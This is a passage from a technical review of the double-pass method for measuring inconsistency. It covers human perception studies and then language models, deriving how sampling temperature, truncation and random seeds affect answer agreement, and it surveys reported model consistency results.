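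Some people exceed the matcher's limit. Barlow measured an efficiency of 50% at 60% correct in a symmetry detection task, nearly twice the limit. In a task where observers had to detect a small increase in contrast, Burgess, Wagner, Jennings and Barlow found efficiencies as high as 83% at 69% correct, where the matcher's limit is 44%. The 83% estimate had a standard error of 15 points, which puts it about two and a half standard errors above the limit.

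### Inexperienced observers

Murray and colleagues' three experts might be unrepresentative. In older studies of probability matching, where people learn how often each outcome occurs, only some participants matched, and practice reduced matching. Shanks and colleagues found that it declined over 1,800 trials, and fewer than half of the participants were still matching at the end. The experts could have stopped matching during their thousands of trials.

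Experiment 2 therefore tested 22 undergraduates, each in a single 40-minute session of 500 trials. Murray and colleagues used the first 100 trials to find the contrasts at which each person would score about 65% and 80%. The other 400 trials used those two contrasts and consisted of 200 repeated pairs. For each of the 21 people whose results they kept, they divided the noise ratio at the lower contrast by the ratio at the higher one and compared the result with the prediction for a noiseless matcher at that person's accuracies.

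The result was lower than a noiseless matcher predicts for 17 of the 21 people. Murray and colleagues report $p < 0.001$, although a one-sided sign test that includes the observed count gives about 0.004. Either value is evidence against noiseless matching. They could not reject a matcher whose internal noise equalled its external noise, because only 10 of the 21 results fell below that model's prediction.

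Matching of any kind also predicts a higher noise ratio at the lower contrast. The ratio was higher there for 12 of 21 people, close to what a constant ratio would produce, but the experiment had little power to distinguish the two possibilities. With about 100 pairs at each contrast, the standard error of a noise ratio is roughly 0.25 when the true value is 1 and almost 1 when it is 2. The results therefore don't show whether novices match and have substantial internal noise, or maximise and have even more of it.

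### Where the matching test can mislead

A rising noise ratio does not prove that an observer is matching. Burgess and Colborne found a small rise at low accuracy for striped patterns but not for discs. They attributed the rise to intrinsic uncertainty, meaning that observers did not know exactly where the faint pattern would appear and so monitored several places. Earlier work had shown that this uncertainty interferes more with finding faint stripes than faint discs.

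A flat ratio also does not exclude every kind of matching, because the prediction assumes that the observer's probabilities are accurate. An observer who always assigns a probability of 0 or 1, even when performing at chance, could match those probabilities and still repeat every answer. Murray and colleagues see little to gain from a model in which observers choose their errors to avoid inconsistency. Moderately exaggerated probabilities would not flatten the ratio enough. If a matcher squares the odds before choosing, the logistic approximation gives a slope of about −4 over the same range of accuracy, which is still too steep for two of the three experts.

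A more natural reason for exaggerated probabilities may be that people overlook some of their own noise. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people account for noise in early perception but overlook noise that arises later, when they combine conflicting information. Someone who overlooks this later noise would be too sure of each answer, and matching would then produce more consistent answers than the accurate model predicts. This matters more for judgements that combine many clear cues than for faint discs, where early noise limits performance.

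Murray and colleagues also expect matching to be more common in tasks of that second type. They cite an experiment by Gifford and colleagues in which people assigned clear tones to two categories whose frequency ranges overlapped, so hearing the tones more precisely would not have helped. Model fits suggested that people matched. However, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, reject probability matching in an estimation task where participants saw the relevant probability distribution. They attribute the variation in responses mainly to noisy estimates of that distribution and to "a noisy or stochastic posterior", which could include randomness in the decision itself.

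Whether a deterministic or a random rule predicts people better depends on what researchers want to predict, so comparing the two may not settle the matter. DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, fitted models to people's judgements of whether a boundary between textures leaned left or right. A deterministic version overestimated accuracy by about 6 to 8 points, and a version that drew its answers at random came closer. But on 1,000 stimuli that five observers judged twice, the deterministic version matched individual answers almost as often as the observers gave the same answer twice, while the random version did worse.

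Their explanation applies to any inconsistent observer. If a person answers "right" to a given image 80% of the time, a model that always answers "right" will match 80% of those answers, while a model that answers "right" at random 80% of the time will match only 68%. These figures are the same whether the person's inconsistency comes from internal noise or from a random rule, so good predictions from a deterministic model are not evidence that the person maximises.

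### Wrong inference without noise

Besides internal noise and random choice, suboptimal inference can also make behaviour variable, meaning that the brain combines information by a fixed but incorrect method. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that this causes most of the variability in complex tasks. Their simplest example is a politician with two weekly approval polls, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll 90% of the weight. A politician who takes a plain average instead adds no noise, but the resulting estimates vary more from week to week, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.5 if true approval stays at 60%.

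A double-pass experiment doesn't measure this variability, because the politician calculates the same average each time the same two poll results arrive. The average varies only across new polls. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* reserves "noise" for intrinsic randomness and "variance" for oversensitivity to particular observations. An oversensitive observer overreacts in the same way when a trial is repeated.

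A wrong method can still affect agreement by amplifying existing noise. Beck and colleagues simulated two detectors that judged whether a striped pattern leaned left or right, after adding a little noise to each pixel to represent noise in the eye. One detector used the best possible filter, and the other used a filter designed for stripes half as wide. When their average responses were set equal, the mismatched detector's output had a standard deviation 54 times that of the other detector.

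The noise ratio $\rho$ might not reveal such a mismatch. If the experimenter's speckle and the noise in the eye are both independent from pixel to pixel, a linear filter scales them by the same factor. A badly chosen filter would then lower the observer's accuracy, and therefore efficiency, without changing $\rho$.

Beck and colleagues also describe a program with no internal noise that recognises handwritten digits by a simplified description of each shape. It may classify a rotated 2 as a 3, and it will do so every time. They argue that people can't avoid such approximations, because the causes of a natural image are too complex to describe exactly, and exact inference would often take too long to be practical. Independent noise in single neurons matters less in their simulations because it averages out in a large population, whereas the errors caused by using the wrong connections remain.

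They accept that the brain has internal noise, which may matter when few neurons are involved or when unpredictable behaviour is useful. They argue from theory and simulations, so their case still requires measuring how much of human error repeats when the same problem is repeated.

### Repeated sequences of evidence

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) made that measurement in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*. Participants saw a rapid sequence of up to 16 "cards", each a clear striped pattern at some angle, and judged which of two or three decks the cards came from. The decks overlapped so heavily that in the two-deck version, even the most informative angle made one deck only 73% likely. Participants therefore had to combine evidence from many cards.

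Drugowitsch and colleagues used the number of cards to help separate three possible sources of error. Sensory noise affects how a person perceives each angle, and inference noise affects how the person interprets each card or adds it to the running total. Both build up as the sequence gets longer. Selection noise enters once, at the final choice, so its size does not depend on the sequence's length. Their formula for selection noise includes posterior probability matching as a special case, and they note that it behaves like noise of constant size added to the final evidence.

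Departures from the best possible choice grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, which rules out selection noise as the main cause. Sensory noise could explain the errors only if it were implausibly large, with people unable to distinguish angles less than about 19 degrees apart in the two-deck task and 23 degrees apart in the three-deck task, although both tasks used the same patterns. In a second experiment, some trials asked only about the last card, and the threshold measured on those trials was 2.4 degrees. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted sensory, inference and selection noise together, inference noise accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

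This result counts against Murray and colleagues' suggestion about clear but ambiguous signals. The patterns were easy to see and the categories overlapped, yet selection noise accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the variability. Ambiguity alone does not seem to be enough to make people match, although different tasks may encourage different strategies, and participants here received feedback after every choice.

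At this stage "inference noise" could still have included fixed mistakes. To separate them, a third experiment showed every sequence twice at different points in the session. Drugowitsch and colleagues wrote the evidence that a person takes from a card at angle $\theta$ as

$$\hat\ell = \ell + f(\theta) + \varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ is the correct evidence, $f(\theta)$ is a systematic error that recurs whenever the sequence does, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error that takes a new value each time. The two presentations share $f$ but not $\varepsilon$. If the total errors have variance $V$ and the systematic part has variance $V_f$, the correlation between the errors on the two passes is $V_f/V$. This is double-pass reasoning applied to what remains after subtracting the correct inference, and so it requires an experimenter who knows what the correct inference is.

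Systematic errors accounted for 33% of the suboptimality with two decks and 37% with three. The rest was random, with sensory and selection noise together contributing less than 10% of the total. The method does not require the experimenter to identify the systematic errors in advance, as long as they stay the same throughout the session.

Drugowitsch and colleagues identified some of the systematic biases by also repeating sequences with the cards in a different order, or with each angle mirrored around the average for its deck. Neither change affects the correct inference, but both made people less consistent. Participants gave too much weight to recent cards and to angles close to horizontal or vertical. These biases explained 72% of the systematic part with two decks and 46% with three.

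This method would count a bias that drifts during the session as random error. If such drift were important, answers should match less often when the two presentations are far apart. However, the split between systematic and random error did not differ significantly between close and distant pairs, and it was similar in the first and second halves of the session. The random error might come from imprecise neural activity or from a method of inference that uses a few random samples by design, and Drugowitsch and colleagues leave that question open.

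These results support half of Beck and colleagues' argument. Most errors arose in inference rather than in the senses, but most did not repeat. The card task has a simple, known solution, so its results may understate the role of fixed errors in tasks such as recognising objects. Strategy and precision are separate, since an observer may follow the correct rule but carry it out badly. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* therefore recommends fitting every candidate strategy both with and without computational imprecision.

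### The argument for human observers

The inference from inconsistent answers to internal noise has five premises.

1. Both presentations give the observer the same evidence. Experimenters control the image exactly, and most participants do not know about the repetition. The surrounding trials can differ, however. In the card task, choices leaned slightly towards the deck that had been correct on the previous trial, though this explained only a small part of the systematic error.

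2. If the evidence is the same and the answer changes, something within the observer has changed. Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026), in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, support this with brain recordings from six people. Answers to identical stimuli matched about 1 to 2 percentage points more often when both presentations coincided with the most favourable phase of a brain rhythm. Hits were more frequent in this phase and false alarms less so, as they would be if internal noise fell. A less random decision rule could produce the same changes, but the observers' sharper tuning to the target's angle and stripe width suggests that perception changed too.

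3. A fixed rule does not change an answer by itself. This follows from the definition of a fixed rule, however poor the rule is, although a poor rule can amplify noise from elsewhere.

4. Observers who match accurate probabilities can't have higher agreement than accuracy. This is a mathematical result, and it fails if their probabilities are too extreme.

5. Practised observers do have higher agreement than accuracy when faint signals make a task hard. The evidence is Murray and colleagues' first experiment and the older data on detecting stripes. Their second experiment does not establish it for novices.

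Together, the premises show that practised observers do not match accurate probabilities in these tasks. To conclude that they maximise, and that all their inconsistency is internal noise, we must also assume that they follow no other random rule. An observer who maximises on most trials but presses a random key on a few would satisfy all five premises, as would one whose choices are slightly random at every level of difficulty. Drugowitsch and colleagues address this by estimating random key presses and selection noise separately, which they can do because they know the correct inference and vary the amount of evidence. An ordinary two-pass experiment with a single level of difficulty does not allow these separate estimates.

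## Sampling temperature as a noise source of known size

The sampling temperature determines exactly how much noise the decoder adds to the logits. An experimenter who also knows how much the logit gap varies between questions can predict the noise ratio that the double-pass method should return.

### Sampling as added noise

A decoder can sample a token without calculating the softmax probabilities. It adds an independent random number to each logit and takes the token with the largest total, and each token's chance of selection is the same as under the softmax. The random numbers must come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, in which the probability of a value below $g$ is $\exp(-e^{-g})$. At temperature $T$ the decoder multiplies each random number by $T$, so the chosen token is

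$$\arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

*FlashSampling* (2026) traces this result, the Gumbel-max trick, to work by Gumbel in 1954. The proof is short. Dividing every total by $T$ does not change which is largest, so let $a_i = z_i/T$. Token $i$ wins with a total of $x$ if its own total is $x$ and all the others are lower. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second and integrating over $x$ gives

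$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{a_i-x}\exp\!\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{a_j}\Big)dx=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

which is the softmax at temperature $T$. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) states the consequence directly: the scale of the noise is the temperature. It also proves that fresh noise at every token reproduces ordinary sampling of whole answers.

According to *DiFR* (2025), most modern inference engines (the software that runs language models), including the widely used vLLM, use this procedure because it is faster on graphics processors than the older method. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the older method requires sorting the tokens or adding up their probabilities in sequence. Both methods give any particular token the same probability, so the double-pass results would be the same.

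With two possible answers, only the difference between their totals matters. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution but has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The decoder therefore answers A when

$$\Delta + T L > 0$$

where $L$ has mean zero and, like the logistic noise that represents a matcher's choices, a standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.81. The probability of this is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, the two-token formula again. Sampling at temperature $T$ thus adds noise with a standard deviation of $1.81T$ to the logit gap.

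This equation has the same form as the human decision variable, $D = E + I$, with the logit gap as $E$ and the sampler's noise as $I$. The noise is added to the evidence at a late stage, as Neri had to assume for people. Unlike a person's internal noise, it also has an absolute size, measured in logits. We can't tell from the equation whether the randomness is noise or strategy, because the same equation also describes a probability matcher.

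### From temperature to a noise ratio

If $p$ is the probability of answering A, two independent answers to the same prompt match with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2T}\right)\right]$$

For a prompt with a logit gap of 1, the model answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, so agreement is 61%. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the probability of A to 81% and agreement to 69%. At 0.2, both figures are about 99%, and under greedy decoding they are 100%.

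A noise ratio also requires external noise, which for a language model is the variation in the logit gap from one prompt to another. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the gap across prompts with the same correct answer. The noise ratio is then

$$\rho=\frac{\pi T}{\sqrt{3}\,s}\approx\frac{1.81\,T}{s}$$

If $s = 2$, the ratio is 0.91 at a temperature of 1, which falls between the two values often quoted for people (0.75 and 1.35). Halving the temperature halves the ratio.

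The table below shows calculated agreement for the single prompt and for a large set of prompts whose gaps are normally distributed with mean zero and $s = 2$. The last column is the noise ratio that the double-pass method would give for the set, calculated from the formula for an observer at chance.

| Temperature | Agreement, one prompt with $\Delta = 1$ | Agreement, set with $s = 2$ | $1.81T/s$ | Apparent noise ratio |
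|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 55% | 62.7% | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 61% | 69.7% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 69% | 76.2% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 81.8% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 92.1% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| towards 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.2, agreement is lower for the set than for the single prompt because some prompts in the set have gaps close to zero. At high temperatures, agreement is higher for the set because other prompts have gaps large enough to withstand the noise.

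The last two columns differ because the double-pass formulas assume normal noise, while the sampler's noise is logistic. At a temperature of 1, a multiplier of 1.70 would be more accurate for this set than 1.81. The correct multiplier rises to 1.77 as the temperature approaches zero and falls towards 1.60 at very high temperatures. But with 500 repeated pairs, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.1 at this noise level, so few experiments would detect the discrepancy.

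The noise ratio depends on $s$ as much as on $T$. A model whose gaps have a standard deviation of 10 would have a ratio of 0.18 at a temperature of 1, the same as the model in the table at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature alone is therefore a poor predictor of how consistent a model's answers will be.

Sampling also lowers accuracy if the gaps usually favour the correct answer. If the gaps favour it by 2 logits on average and $s$ is still 2, greedy decoding is right on 84% of prompts, and sampling at a temperature of 1 is right on about 77.5%.

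### Calibrating the double-pass estimate

Suppose the model also has some other source of noise, such as residual randomness, that shifts the logit gap by a new amount on each pass with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If this noise is independent of the sampler, the variances add, and the squared noise ratio is

$$\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{s^2}+\frac{\pi^2}{3s^2}\,T^2$$

This is a straight line in $T^2$. An experimenter could run the double-pass method at several temperatures and plot the estimated $\rho^2$ against $T^2$. The slope would reflect the sampler, and the intercept everything else. The equivalent noise method does something similar with people, but it adds noise to the stimulus, while temperature adds it inside the observer.

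For example, if $\sigma_0 = 0.5$ and $s = 2$, the slope is 0.82 and the intercept is 0.0625. Dividing the intercept by the slope and taking the square root gives 0.28, so the other noise is as large as the noise from a sampler at a temperature of 0.28. This step does not require knowing $s$.

The intercept depends mostly on measurements at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, the other noise in this example would reduce agreement from 100% to 89%. At a temperature of 1, it would reduce agreement by only 0.7 percentage points, which is well within the sampling error for 500 pairs.

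This calibration is a derivation, not an experimental result, and it relies on several assumptions. The experimenter must use the same prompts at every temperature, because a different set could have a different $s$. The other noise must be independent of the sampler and the same size at every temperature. The model must answer with a single token, so that the temperature cannot affect the logits.

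The calculation also treats logistic noise as normally distributed, which bends the line slightly. A straight line fitted to the squares of the five apparent noise ratios in the table has a slope of 0.69 instead of 0.82. Its intercept is 0.018, even though the sampler is the only source of noise in the calculated model. An analyst could mistake that intercept for other noise equivalent to a temperature of 0.16. Comparing the data with a curve simulated from the exact logistic formula would avoid the error.

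If a vendor fixes the temperature, the experimenter can measure only one point on the line. The double-pass estimate then combines the sampler's noise with any other noise, and repeating the experiment at the same temperature would not separate them.

### Agreement from token probabilities

Where the interface reports token probabilities, an experimenter can calculate the expected agreement without a second pass. For $N$ prompts with two possible answers, it is

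$$\bar P_A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[p_n^2+(1-p_n)^2\right]$$

When a prompt has more than two possible answers, its term is the sum of the squared probabilities of all of them. Expected accuracy is the average probability of the correct answer, so the experimenter does not need to sample a first pass either.

Conde and colleagues recommend reading probabilities this way when a model rates words. In one of their examples, a model rates the familiarity of "zucchini" as 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%. The average rating is 4.3, but greedy decoding would always return 4. Two sampled ratings would match 42% of the time (0.1² + 0.5² + 0.4²).

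Calculating agreement from the probabilities is also more precise than measuring it from two sampled passes. For 500 prompts from the set with $s = 2$ at a temperature of 1, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points with two sampled passes and 0.7 points with the probabilities, where the remaining error comes only from the choice of prompts. Two sampled passes would need more than eight times as many prompts to be as precise. Because the probabilities determine each logit gap, one query per prompt is enough to calculate agreement at every temperature.

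The formula assumes that the probabilities stay the same between passes. If the probability of A varies from call to call with variance $v$, agreement calculated from a single reading is too high by $2v$ on average. This error is only 0.2 percentage points if the probability typically moves by 3 percentage points.

A second pass can still test the software. If measured agreement differs from the calculated value by more than sampling error, the decoder may have ignored the temperature setting, discarded some tokens or reused its random numbers.

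### Where the formula needs correcting

**Truncation.** Many decoders discard unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. In the procedure *DiFR* describes, the software sets the logits of the other tokens to minus infinity, so no amount of noise can cause them to be sampled.

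With two answers, a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.9, the decoder discards the less likely answer whenever the other has a probability of at least 90%, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. This happens for 27% of prompts in the set with $s = 2$. The model then always gives the same answer to those prompts, which raises the average agreement from 69.7% to 72.2% and lowers the apparent noise ratio from 0.85 to 0.75. A top-k of 1, which Conde and colleagues describe as typical when researchers collect word ratings, removes all of the sampler's noise at any temperature.

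**Several spellings of one answer.** A model may give answer B as "B", "b" or "(B". The probability of B is then the sum over all these forms, and the gap between the answers depends on the temperature. Suppose A has one form with a logit of 1 and B has two forms with logits of 0.5 each. Greedy decoding chooses A, but at a temperature of 1 the model answers B 55% of the time. The preferred answer changes at a temperature of about 0.72. In such cases, raising the temperature changes the model's preference as well as adding noise, so the calibration line no longer applies.

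Conde and colleagues point out that a number with decimals usually takes more tokens than a whole number. When a model writes a number one digit at a time, the decoder adds new noise at each digit, and a change in the first digit alters the value far more than a change in the last. Adding noise to a single decision variable does not describe this process. Suppose a model writes a two-digit answer whose first digit is 4 with probability 60% and 3 with probability 40%. After a 4, all second digits are almost equally likely, and after a 3, the second digit is always 9. The most likely number is 39, but greedy decoding chooses 4 first and ends with a number in the forties that had a probability of only about 6%. Two sampled answers would match about 20% of the time, although their first digits would match 52% of the time.

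**Fixed seeds.** Software generates random numbers from a starting value, the seed. If both passes use the same seed, the decoder may add the same Gumbel noise each time. *Waste Not, Want Not* (De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) uses this on purpose to make a model respond more similarly to rewordings of a question. The paper proves that two draws with shared noise always match if the probabilities are identical. When the probabilities differ, the draws still match more often than independent ones. If the probability of A is 70% on one pass and 60% on the other, the paper's formula gives 90% agreement with shared noise, compared with 54% for independent draws.

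If both passes use the same seed, their internal noise is perfectly correlated. If the logits also do not change, the apparent noise ratio is zero at every temperature. The double-pass method therefore requires a new seed for the second pass.

### Measured agreement at different temperatures

Several groups have measured how consistency changes with temperature, but they define consistency differently. If a model gives one answer to a question 90% of the time and a second answer the other 10%, two answers match 82% of the time, five are all identical 59% of the time, and at least nine out of ten are identical 74% of the time. In groups of five, an answer agrees with its group's majority 90% of the time on average. *LLM4Trust* (2026) counts a question as inconsistent if any of five answers differs, so its measure of inconsistency would be 41% for this question, although only 18% of pairs disagree.

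In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models each question in a four-choice general-knowledge benchmark ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. The table gives the percentage of consistent questions for five of the models.

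| Model | $T = 0.3$ | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

All five models became less consistent as the temperature rose, but their consistency differed greatly at the same temperature. The ratio $1.81T/s$ would predict this if the larger models have much wider logit gaps. Size can't explain the difference between the two versions of Llama-3-8B, so instruction tuning may also widen the gaps.

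Qwen's results allow a more specific check. If most gaps are much larger than the sampler's noise, only questions close to a tie will receive inconsistent answers. Doubling the temperature doubles the range of gaps that count as close, so the percentage of inconsistent questions should be proportional to the temperature. Qwen answered 4%, 9% and 13% of questions inconsistently at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Scaling down from the 13% predicts 3.9% and 9.1% at the two lower temperatures. These predictions agree well with the results, though Pinhanez and colleagues used top-k sampling, reported rounded percentages and did not measure the gaps themselves. The proportional rule cannot apply to Llama-3-8B, which answered 47% of questions inconsistently even at the lowest temperature.

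Accuracy showed the same division between models. It fell from 59% to 43% for Llama-3-8B as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, but stayed at 80.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. In *LLM4Trust*, accuracy had no clear relationship with temperature across models.

A model can be very consistent even at a high temperature. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview repeatedly gave yes-or-no scores at a temperature of 1. Agreement between repeated runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.886 and 0.969. If the two scores were equally common, about 94–98% of pairs would have matched. The models agreed much less with human raters (0.56 to 0.75 on a similar scale), so many of their errors must have recurred on every run.

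Temperature had a larger effect on a more subjective task. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, asked two models to label patterns of biased thinking in 2,530 texts, with five runs for each setting. With one prompt, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered Fleiss' kappa from 0.78 to 0.73 for GPT-4 and from 0.63 to 0.52 for GPT-4o. With another prompt, it fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and from 0.62 to 0.54 for GPT-4o. The shortfall from perfect agreement (1 − kappa) grew by 21–32% while the temperature rose by 40%. A less than proportional increase is plausible for a task with many near-ties, since disagreement cannot grow indefinitely. However, the models could give several labels per text, which the two-answer formula does not cover.

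Temperature also affects whether a model refuses a request. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from five seeds 98.7% of the time at a temperature of zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. Agreement between two separate responses would be lower, because the single response here is one of the five that determine the verdict.

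*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (Nowak, Figge and Häussler, 2025) found one of the largest reported declines in consistency. Models sorted 1,000 descriptions of app updates into seven categories and 1,000 app reviews into nine categories that could overlap. Each model completed three runs per setting. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, Mistral Large's consistency rate fell from 0.973 to 0.828 on the updates and from 0.911 to 0.611 on the reviews. GPT-4.1's rate on the updates barely changed, from 0.970 to 0.968.

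Nowak and colleagues set the same seed for all three runs at every temperature, so these figures are not a clean test of sampling noise. If the seed worked as intended, the runs shared their noise and answers changed only when the logits did. GPT-4.1's flat curve could therefore mean that its gaps were large or that the seed worked. Mistral Large's decline suggests that at least some of its randomness was new on each run, and the decline might have been steeper with different seeds.

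They assigned every invalid answer to a fallback category, which could also raise the consistency rate because two garbled responses to the same text could count as a match. Garbled responses became more common at higher temperatures, and the output at a temperature of 2 was so disordered that they excluded it from the analysis.

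## Choice strategies under sampling and under greedy decoding

The case against probability matching in practised human observers was that their agreement between passes stayed above their accuracy when the task was hard. In a language model, changing the decoder can create or remove that pattern without changing the network. If the logits are calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time, then sampling at a temperature of 1 is posterior probability matching and greedy decoding is maximising.

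### The human premises applied to a model

The argument about human observers assumed that both presentations give them the same evidence. A language model meets this assumption more easily than a person does, because the same prompt in a fresh conversation gives the same logits, apart from residual randomness.

The next premise was that if an observer gives a different answer to the same evidence, something within the observer has changed. In a language model, the change is usually in the decoder's random number. The premise is therefore true if "the observer" includes both the network and the decoder, but if it means the network alone, a changed answer shows only that the logit gap was small enough for the sampler's noise to overcome.

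Greedy decoding is a fixed rule, which cannot change an answer by itself, so agreement between passes should be close to 100% whatever the network has computed. High agreement was informative about practised human observers because they could have answered less consistently, but under greedy decoding it only reflects the experimenter's choice of setting.

The mathematical premise was that an observer who chooses each option with the probability that it is correct cannot have higher agreement than accuracy. A calibrated network sampled at a temperature of 1 chooses this way, and its agreement equals its accuracy. The table gives values calculated for other temperatures, in a two-choice task where the average evidence on A trials and B trials differs by one standard deviation ($d' = 1$).

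| Decoder | Accuracy | Agreement | Apparent noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, $T = 2$ | 55.9% | 53.4% | 3.2 |
| Sampling, $T = 1$ | 60.2% | 60.2% | 1.7 |
| Sampling, $T = 0.5$ | 64.8% | 71.9% | 0.85 |
| Greedy | 69.1% | 100% | 0 |

The last premise was that practised people have higher agreement than accuracy on hard trials. The calibrated network shows this pattern at a temperature of 0.5 but not at 1. An analyst who applied the human argument to both sets of answers would therefore reject matching at 0.5 and accept it at 1. Both conclusions would correctly describe the network and decoder together, but neither would establish anything about the network alone.

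### What the accuracy test measures

Murray and colleagues also tested whether the apparent noise ratio rises as accuracy falls. To see why it does for a calibrated network, let $x$ be the evidence on one trial, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+d'/2$ on A trials and $-d'/2$ on B trials. The log odds in favour of A are

$$L=\log\frac{\phi(x-d'/2)}{\phi(x+d'/2)}=d'x$$

One unit of evidence therefore corresponds to $d'$ logits. At a temperature of 1, the sampler's noise of 1.81 logits gives a noise ratio of about $1.81/d'$, the same as for the human matcher. This ratio rises as the items get harder.

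Murray and colleagues report apparent ratios of 1.89 for a noiseless matcher at 58% accuracy and 0.93 at 75%. A matcher reaches these accuracies when $d'$ is 0.866 and 1.845, and the formula then gives 2.09 and 0.98 (the latter is more precise than the 0.95 quoted earlier). These values are too high by about 11% and 6% because the sampler's noise is logistic, while the double-pass method assumes normal noise. Entering equal values for accuracy and agreement into the double-pass equations avoids the approximation and gives 1.90 and 0.93, almost exactly the published figures.

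An experimenter does not know a person's choice rule, so a rising curve is evidence about it. With a language model, the experimenter often knows the rule but not how the logit gaps change with difficulty. In a hypothetical second network, the gaps are calibrated at $d' = 2$ but keep the same standard deviation, 2 logits, on harder items. The next table compares the two networks when both are sampled at a temperature of 1.

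| $d'$ | Calibrated: accuracy and agreement | Calibrated: apparent ratio | Fixed spread: accuracy | Fixed spread: agreement | Fixed spread: apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.5% | 0.87 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 69.0% | 1.13 | 71.5% | 74.4% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 1.66 | 64.8% | 71.9% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 52.9% | 3.2 | 57.5% | 70.3% | 0.85 |

The fixed-spread network has an almost flat curve, which in a person would suggest a maximiser with constant internal noise. Yet the decoder samples from both networks in the same way. The second network is overconfident on hard items, so the decoder samples the less probable answer less often, which makes the network's answers more consistent and more accurate. Under greedy decoding, the two networks would give identical answers.

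The curve therefore tests whether the gaps shrink in proportion to $d'$. Temperature does not affect the result, because halving it roughly halves every ratio in the calibrated column and leaves the ratio at $d' = 1$ about twice the ratio at $d' = 2$. An experimenter with access to token probabilities could skip the double pass and plot the spread of the gaps against difficulty.

### A model told to randomise

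So far, the network's probabilities have represented uncertainty about the correct answer. Now suppose the prompt tells the model to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. A network that followed the instruction perfectly would have a logit gap of 0.85, the same as the uncertain network in the earlier example with two rows of dashes. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce the requested mixture, and two passes would agree 58% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would answer A 84% of the time, and under greedy decoding it would always answer A.

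The network computed the right mixture of answers, but greedy decoding always selected the most probable one. An analyst who saw only the greedy answers would wrongly conclude that the model had not followed the instruction and had maximised instead. At a temperature of 1, the analyst could mistake the 42% of answers that changed for internal noise, although the prompt asked for this variation.

Current models rarely compute the right mixture. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, using nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. He ran three open-weight models on his own hardware, where he controlled the temperature and disabled truncation. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4's immediate one-letter answers were always the letter with the higher stated probability. This held for all 23,040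 answers, 3,840 at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5.

The less likely letter never appeared in 3,840 answers at a temperature of 1.5, so its average probability was probably below 0.08%. If the gap between the two letters' logits were the same for every prompt, it would have to exceed roughly 10. A two-to-one mixture at a temperature of 1 needs a gap of only 0.69. Gemma 4 therefore maximises in this task because of what its network computes, and no reasonable temperature setting would make it match probabilities instead.

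The other two open-weight models were less predictable, but they did not follow the instructions either. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers. However, it favoured whichever letter the prompt named first, choosing it 56% of the time even when its stated probability was 1%. Qwen3.8 came closer to the stated probabilities, with an average error of 9.1 percentage points across the nine tested. Raising the temperature made its choices less extreme, but they still did not match the stated probabilities.

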